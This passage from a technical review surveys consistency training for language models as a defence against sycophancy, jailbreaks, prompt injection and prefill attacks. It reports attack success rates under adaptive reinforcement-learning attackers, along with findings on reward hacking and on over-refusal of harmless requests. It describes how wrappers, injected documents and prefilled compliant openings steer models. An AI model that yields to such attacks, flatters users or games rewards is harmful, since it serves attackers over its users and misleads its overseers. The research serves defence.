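1. Increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, and try several step sizes and many random starting points. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, tests a logit-alignment defence with up to 500 steps and several attack losses.

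2. Run AutoAttack and look at its parts separately. If Square Attack succeeds more often than PGD, the network is probably masking gradients. The reverse result doesn't clear the network. In the MNIST tests by Mosbach and colleagues, a different attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many restarts reduced it to 5.0%.

3. Remove the limit on the attack. Accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker may now replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting systems, reports a classifier that still scored 16% under an iterative attack with a limit of 255/255, which showed that the attack was failing.

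4. Measure whether the attack has converged. Li and colleagues use ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, ∇L⟩, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the final image, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit if the slope stayed the same. A high value means that the attack stopped too early. A value of zero can also mean that it is stuck on a small peak, so this check does not replace random restarts.

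5. Do not use smooth attack behaviour as a measure of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

6. Attack the features as well as the output. The evaluator should search for the allowed change that moves the penalised features furthest, then report the largest distances along with the average. The attack must also cover every part of the defence, as the failure of the defence based on layer votes showed.

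7. Test for collapse by comparing each feature distance with the distances between natural images of different classes. A cosine similarity of 0.99 is uninformative if images of cats and trucks also have a similarity of 0.99. Natural accuracy belongs next to every divergence figure for the same reason.

8. Train the network several times with different random seeds. A single run could have missed the instability in TRADES.

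9. Use tested attack code, and give every defence the same computing budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unverified implementations and uneven budgets can make networks look more robust than they are. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations of gradient-based attacks so that evaluators can choose a reliable one.

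## Matching activations in language models

Language models often answer a question well on its own but badly when misleading text surrounds it. The argument for feature penalties applies directly here. The plain prompt is the natural input, and the same request inside the misleading text (the wrapped prompt) is the adversarial input. A developer trains the model to process both the same way.

Researchers have tried matching activations on several failures. In sycophancy, a user mentions a wrong answer and the model agrees with it. In a jailbreak, role-play or another framing gets the model to fulfil a request it would refuse if asked plainly. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes for someone else.

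These attacks have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. A wrapper can add hundreds of words, so the two prompts may be very different. But both contain the same request and therefore have the same right response.

The features are usually residual-stream activations. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to every token's feature vector, and this running total is the residual stream. A 100-token prompt in a 26-layer model produces 2,600 vectors to compare, one for each token after each layer.

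### Overwriting the activations

Before training anything, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching activations would help, as reported in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded the model's activations on a plain question, then ran it on a wrapped version of the question and overwrote the activations with the recorded ones. The wrapped version might add that a maths expert usually picks a certain wrong option. They padded the start of the shorter prompt to align the two.

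The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. Patching every layer raised this to 86%, and patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%.

If the features were identical everywhere, then by premise 1 the wrapped question would get the same answer as the plain one. Irpan and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining 14%. One is ordinary error. Gemma 2 2B answers only 61.0% of plain MMLU questions correctly. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the one suggested in the wrapped question about 13% of the time even when asked the plain question. On this rough estimate, nearly all of the 14% could be failures of premise 4, in which both prompts get the same wrong answer.

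The other explanation concerns premise 1. Patching covers the prompt but not the response. The model generates its response one token at a time, and for each new token its attention layers use information from the prompt. If that information still includes the wrapper's text, the response depends on something besides the matched features.

This probably also explains why patching one layer works less well. The layers after layer 20 receive activations from the plain prompt, but every response token also passes through the layers before layer 20, where it still attends to the wrapped prompt. The wrapper can therefore still affect the response when only one layer is matched. Irpan and colleagues likewise conclude that more thorough patching leaves the wrapper fewer ways to affect the outcome.

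### Training the match into the weights

A developer can't patch a real attack, because that would require knowing the plain version of the attacker's prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained the model to produce the plain prompt's activations by itself. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), minimises

average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped) − sg(h₀(plain))‖²

where h is the residual-stream activation at token t and layer l under the current weights, h₀ is the same activation under the weights before training, and sg is a stop-gradient. The target comes from the original model, as in FARE, so it can't drift during training.

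The average covers only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all positions, but training became unstable. If the wrapper comes before the question, the shared run includes the whole question. Attention can carry the wrapper's influence forward into those tokens, and the loss penalises the resulting difference in activations. If the wrapper comes last, the shared run may be a single marker for the end of the prompt.

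Even a loss of zero would not secure the same response, because the loss doesn't constrain the vectors at the wrapper's own tokens, and the response tokens can attend to them. ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 48.9% to 64.0%, about 40% of the gain from patching every layer. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the tokens that the loss leaves out, and some from training that brings the activations closer without making them equal.

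### Training on outputs instead

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an existing method that does not use activations. In BCT, the model first answers the plain prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. BCT is therefore roughly analogous to logit pairing, and ACT to a feature penalty.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

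| Model | Sycophancy avoided: untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak success: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

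ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy about equally well, but BCT is much better against jailbreaks. Across ClearHarm and a second test set, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded an average of 57.5% of the time before training, 38.1% after ACT, and 5.7% after BCT.

However, BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Gemini originally answered about 94% of them, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. This test used only 191 requests, all chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Combining the two methods gave nearly the same results as BCT alone (6.6% and 75.7%). Irpan and colleagues suspect that the gradient from BCT was much larger than the one from ACT.

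Irpan and colleagues had expected that matching activations would either prove too difficult or clearly beat training on outputs, but neither happened. They also tracked the distance between plain and wrapped activations while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. ACT kept the distance small, as intended, and BCT increased it, but the two models ended up equally resistant. So a model can learn to behave the same way on two prompts while its activations for them move further apart. The converse of premise 2 is therefore false for real language models as well as in the two-feature example. They didn't report the distance for the jailbreak runs, where BCT did much better.

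Both methods treat the model's response to the plain prompt as correct. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak. They warn that without such a filter, consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe.

### Adaptive attacks on reasoning models

The jailbreak tests included some wrappers not used in training, but none designed to defeat the trained models. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran a harder test of premise 3 in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They added attackers that learn from the defended model's responses, and used five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

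When a model reasons before answering, BCT has to train on the whole chain of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, while ACT in this version trains on about six. A jailbreak often rewords the request completely, so it and the original prompt share only the formatting markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn. These markers carry no content of their own, but by the time the model processes them, attention has gathered information from the whole prompt.

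To limit side effects, Shah and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original activations (or outputs, for BCT) on ordinary prompts. Both methods used the same data, with 500 pairs of plain and wrapped prompts for prompt injection and about 100 for jailbreaks.

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate small language model to attack each defended model, rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacker had eight attempts per document to make the response begin with a chosen word for prompt injection, and 40 attempts per request for jailbreaks. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

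| Model | Injection: undefended | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak: undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 88% | 33% | 57% |

ACT usually resisted attacks better than BCT, reversing their earlier ranking on jailbreaks. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was especially large for Qwen3-8B. On three sets of fixed injections, attacks succeeded at most 4.0% of the time against BCT and 2.7% against ACT. The trained attacker raised these rates to 94.4% and 59.3%.

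There are several exceptions. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT blocked slightly more injections than ACT, but it reduced accuracy on simple classification tasks with no attack from 69.6% to 6.7%. Accuracy after ACT was 66.8%. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither method stopped the injections, and another table in the paper lists both at 100%.

Results were more mixed for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. BCT did better on all three sets of fixed injections. On one of them, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Under the adaptive attacker, ACT blocked more injections. But in 68.5% of cases, at least one of the eight attempts ended with the BCT model completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The figure for the ACT model was only 39.8%, the same as for the undefended model. Some of ACT's lower attack success may therefore come from responses that neither obeyed the attacker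 nor completed the user's task.

ACT also reduced general ability more than BCT did. In the jailbreak experiments, ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while BCT lowered it by at most 2.4. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients through the defended model. Such an attacker could search for text that changes the activations at the six matched tokens, much as Sabour and colleagues directly attacked the features of image classifiers.

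### Refusal before reasoning

Shah and colleagues investigated why ACT withstands new jailbreaks. They saved the reasoning in which undefended models had justified complying with successful jailbreaks, inserted it into the defended models in place of their own reasoning, and let those models write the final answer. For all five models, the ACT versions still refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT versions mostly followed the inserted reasoning. The ACT version of Qwen3-8B refused all 82 requests even when the researchers also inserted the first sentence of a compliant answer after the reasoning.

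BCT seems to teach a model to pair safe reasoning with a safe answer, so replacing the reasoning removes much of the protection. ACT changes the activations just before reasoning begins, and the model apparently still refuses regardless of what comes next.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues measured the direction of that change by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the matched tokens, which gave one vector per layer. Adding enough of this vector to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse 100% of jailbreaks. At the same strength, it also refused 20.7% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the vector from the ACT model reduced refusals from about 95% to 1.2%.

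This worked cleanly on the two Qwen3 models and partially on the other three. On the smaller Qwen3 model, the vector also made the model refuse 56.1% of harmless prompts. Where the result holds, it fits the earlier point that the direction of a feature change matters more than its size. ACT penalises the whole distance between two sets of activations, but much of the benefit may come from moving them along one direction that controls refusal.

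It also suggests that ACT may partly teach the model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, without teaching it to recognise the request inside. Every plain prompt in the jailbreak pairs is a request that the model refuses, so the training always pulls wrapped prompts towards activations that lead to refusal. The training on ordinary prompts works against this, but MMLU scores don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

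### Which part of the model to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to enforce the match. BCT matches the outputs, and ACT matches the residual stream. The paper introduces MLPCT, which matches activations inside the feed-forward part of each layer, and AttCT, which matches the attention weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

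Sycophancy is measured by how much more often a model picks an answer when the user suggests it. The table shows how much of this effect remained after training, averaged over five models, along with jailbreak success on ClearHarm. One table in the paper lists a jailbreak result for ACT, but according to the caption of another, the tests did not include ACT, so that entry is blank here.

| Training | Sycophancy left, held-out questions | Sycophancy left, MMLU | Jailbreak success |
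|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 8.5% | 27% |

All three internal methods nearly removed this kind of sycophancy, while BCT barely reduced it. Irpan and colleagues, who searched for the best learning rate for each method, found the two approaches equally effective, including on Gemma 3 4B, where BCT had no effect in the newer tests. The weak BCT result may therefore partly reflect the training settings. The gains also carried over poorly to a different set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, on which the models were sycophantic 90% of the time before training and between 78% and 84% after it, depending on the method.

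AttCT's advantage on jailbreaks is also an average across models. Qwen3-4B refused almost everything before training, and AttCT raised the success rate of attacks on it from 6% to 27%.

In Gemma 3 4B, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shifted the model's activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output of one middle layer. BCT's shift was unrelated to the other three at that point and partly opposed to them in a deeper layer. When Gautam and colleagues copied a single residual-stream activation from the ACT-trained model into the original model, they recovered 78% of ACT's improvement on questions that only the ACT-trained model got right. They copied it at a fairly late layer and at the token where the model gives its answer, so a large effect is not surprising given premise 1.

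They also tested whether the size of an activation change predicts a successful jailbreak. They put harmful requests into several wrappers and compared the cases where three models complied with those where they refused. The wrappers changed the activations a great deal, but by nearly the same amount in both groups. Measuring the size of the change would therefore have revealed the presence of a wrapper, but not whether it worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes the same distinction by scoring prompt-injection detectors separately on successful and failed attacks.

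### When the match misses the attack

Prefill attacks are an especially clear example of the limits of premise 1. The attacker leaves the prompt alone and writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. Because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, the prompt's activations are exactly the same with and without the attack. The model still behaves differently, because its next words also depend on the inserted ones.

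ACT has nothing to train on in this case because the divergence it penalises is already zero. Gautam and colleagues found that the inserted words raised the compliance rate by 44 percentage points in the untrained models and by 65 after ACT. BCT, which trains on the positions where the inserted words have their effect, reduced this increase to zero.

This seems to conflict with the finding that ACT models refused even after a compliant opening, but the training data differed. Shah and colleagues trained on jailbreaks, where the wrapper comes before the matched tokens and changes their activations. The model could learn to refuse from those pairs, and it still refused when someone inserted text later. Prefill attacks leave the activations of the matched tokens unchanged, so training on them gives the model no such difference to learn from.

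Matching activations can also do harm. Some models write increasingly distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT almost eliminated this behavior in Gemma 3 27B, but all three internal methods made it worse. However, the BCT model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, and jailbreak success on it rose from 49% to 87%. Ignoring pressure is right when a user is merely dissatisfied, but a model should not keep cooperating regardless of the request.

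### When the plain response is already wrong

Africa and Mani (2026) examine premise 4 in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models on bad examples to give them a fault, applied consistency training, and measured whether the fault grew or shrank. The table gives the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, over 20 runs per entry.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
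|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training greatly reduced two of the faults but increased sycophancy, which Irpan and colleagues had used it to prevent. ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of its 20 runs.

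Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered plain prompts well, so matching activations spread that good behaviour to wrapped prompts. The models with an induced fault often responded sycophantically even to plain prompts, so matching spread the fault instead. Africa and Mani's explanation doesn't easily fit all of the data. In their published example of a training pair, the plain prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

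They also suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens faults that stay the same. Reward hacking took many forms in their data, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. The responses of a small and a large model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The increase in sycophancy depends heavily on whether the model has had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Most deployed assistants have had this training, so the risk is mainly for developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning. Africa and Mani recommend correcting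 sycophancy first and repeating the safety tests afterwards.
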